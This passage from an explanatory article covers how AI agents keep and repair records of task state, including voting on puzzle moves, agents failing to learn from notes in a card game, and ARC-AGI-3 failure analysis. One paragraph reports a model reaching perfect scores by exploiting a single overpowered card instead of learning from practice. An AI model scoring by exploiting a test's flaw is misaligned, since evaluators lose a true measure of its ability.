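| 1 in 100 | practically 0% | practically 0% | 34% | 98.9% |

A few extra votes help a great deal, and the lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. But the formula assumes that errors are independent. If the model tends to make the same mistake in a certain position, more votes won't help. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves and found none that went wrong both times. In the full run, one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

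The researchers reduced repeated errors by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones, so the program discarded any answer that reached 750 tokens. When the researchers had a program repair the format instead of discarding the answer, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves.

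The method depends on a task that splits cleanly into steps. The whole state of the Tower of Hanoi fits into one line, and the right move depends on nothing else. The strategy also allows only one move in each position, so a program can count identical answers as votes. Few office tasks meet these conditions. Two good replies to a customer will rarely match word for word, and the right reply may depend on a promise made weeks ago. Someone also has to divide the task into steps beforehand. Meyerson and colleagues took the steps as given and left open how a system might find them itself.

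The steps must also be easy enough that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. Checkers Jumping does not meet this condition, because models consistently write the wrong position at a few hard steps. Pushkin and Abbé found that o4-mini with voting solved the puzzle in 76 per cent of runs with 11 pieces on each side, 16 per cent with 12 and none with 13.

Pushkin and Abbé got better results by having the model write out the next eight steps instead of one when the votes on a step disagreed. The model did this from the current position and also from the one before it, and the program then took a vote on the disputed step among these longer answers. With this method, o4-mini succeeded in 76 per cent of runs with 13 pieces. Pushkin and Abbé think that a wrong position can lead to a contradiction a few steps later, which gives the model a chance to correct itself that it doesn't get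 when it writes only one step. Different steps were hard for different models, so a vote among several models might also help, although they did not test this.

Voting would also fail in the shop if every call made the same error. If the fourth line had read only "Return: 2 chairs", every call might take it to mean that the shop had sent two chairs back to the supplier, and the vote would then be unanimous but wrong.

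### Notes that leave out what matters

So far, the developer has largely decided what the record should contain, but in an unfamiliar task the agent has to work this out itself. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports a test of this with Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card game about exploring a wilderness. Agents received the rulebook, a card database and a map, and played the same part of the game 10 or 30 times. Only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted. The instructions encouraged the agents to take notes and learn from their mistakes.

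In July 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed hardly any sign of improving with practice, and they stayed far below an experienced player, who completed 20 of 21 objectives. The agents' main weakness was fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and shortens the game. The experienced player took about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, compared with 2.1 for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 and 3.5 for random play. The agents also tried few of the 32 basic types of deck, although the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. An agent that always plays the same deck can't compare it with others, however careful its notes are.

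Epoch AI also gave the agents a strategy guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of. With it, they completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives, and a later, more detailed guide helped more. The agents could therefore make some use of good notes, though they failed to write such notes themselves.

Newer models play much better. Epoch AI reports that since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the strongest models have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally matched the best players. According to an October 2026 update summarised on Epoch AI's researcher page *Benjamin Ou*, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned. The agents have the card database from the start, so a model could spot such a card before its first game. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that the model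 learned from its notes.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looks more closely at how such learning fails. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules by trial and error. At least two people without special training have solved each game. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. ARC Prize had coding agents compare 160 recorded runs with a written solution for each game, and a person checked the findings.

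According to ARC Prize, Opus tended to form a confident but wrong theory from its experience. In one game, its theory was that a click moved its character to a new place, and it still solved the first level in 37 actions because the level could be completed despite this mistake. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

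GPT-5.5 had trouble compressing its experience at all. In a game based on mirrored movement, it named the mirror effect but did not commit to it, then considered whether it was playing Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5.5's reasoning came from special runs that asked for fuller explanations, so it may differ a little from its reasoning in the scored runs. The analysis covers only these two models, and later ones may fail differently or less often.

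A larger memory would not have helped in either case, because the models had seen the relevant events but had not worked out which mattered. Opus would have stored the wrong theory, and GPT-5.5 would have stored the right one among several others.

The same thing can happen with the chairs. Suppose that 12 of the 20 chairs in the shop are set aside for a customer who will collect them on Friday. A record that only counts chairs will correctly show 20, and the agent will accept an order for 18 when only 8 are available. Adding up the transactions with a program or counting the chairs in the shop would also give 20.

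### Which failures each record can repair

The records differ in which failures they can repair:

| Failure | In the shop | What can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | The agent no longer knows the total | Any of the four records, if the entry is right |
| Wrong update | The agent subtracts a return | Adding up the full list again, a checker, a vote if errors are independent, or a program |
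| Wrong choice of what to record | Nobody notes the reserved chairs | Someone who knows or discovers that the fact matters |
| Stale entry | Someone takes a chair without recording it | A fresh look at the world |

Forgetting is the easiest problem to fix, but it affects models least when they keep the full history in their context. Wrong updates are a bigger problem, and it is often worth having a program keep the record instead, which is possible whenever the update rules are known and the program sees every event. Where the rules are less clear, PoS shows that having the same model check again can help, although it may miss its own mistake a second time.

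Even a checker that works perfectly can miss stale entries. PoS checks only entries that are new or have just changed. If a colleague moves a file without the agent seeing it, the old location contradicts nothing in the record, so no check will flag it. The agent would have to look at the files again to find the change. Recording more facts makes it less likely that the record leaves out one that matters, but it also adds entries that can go out of date.
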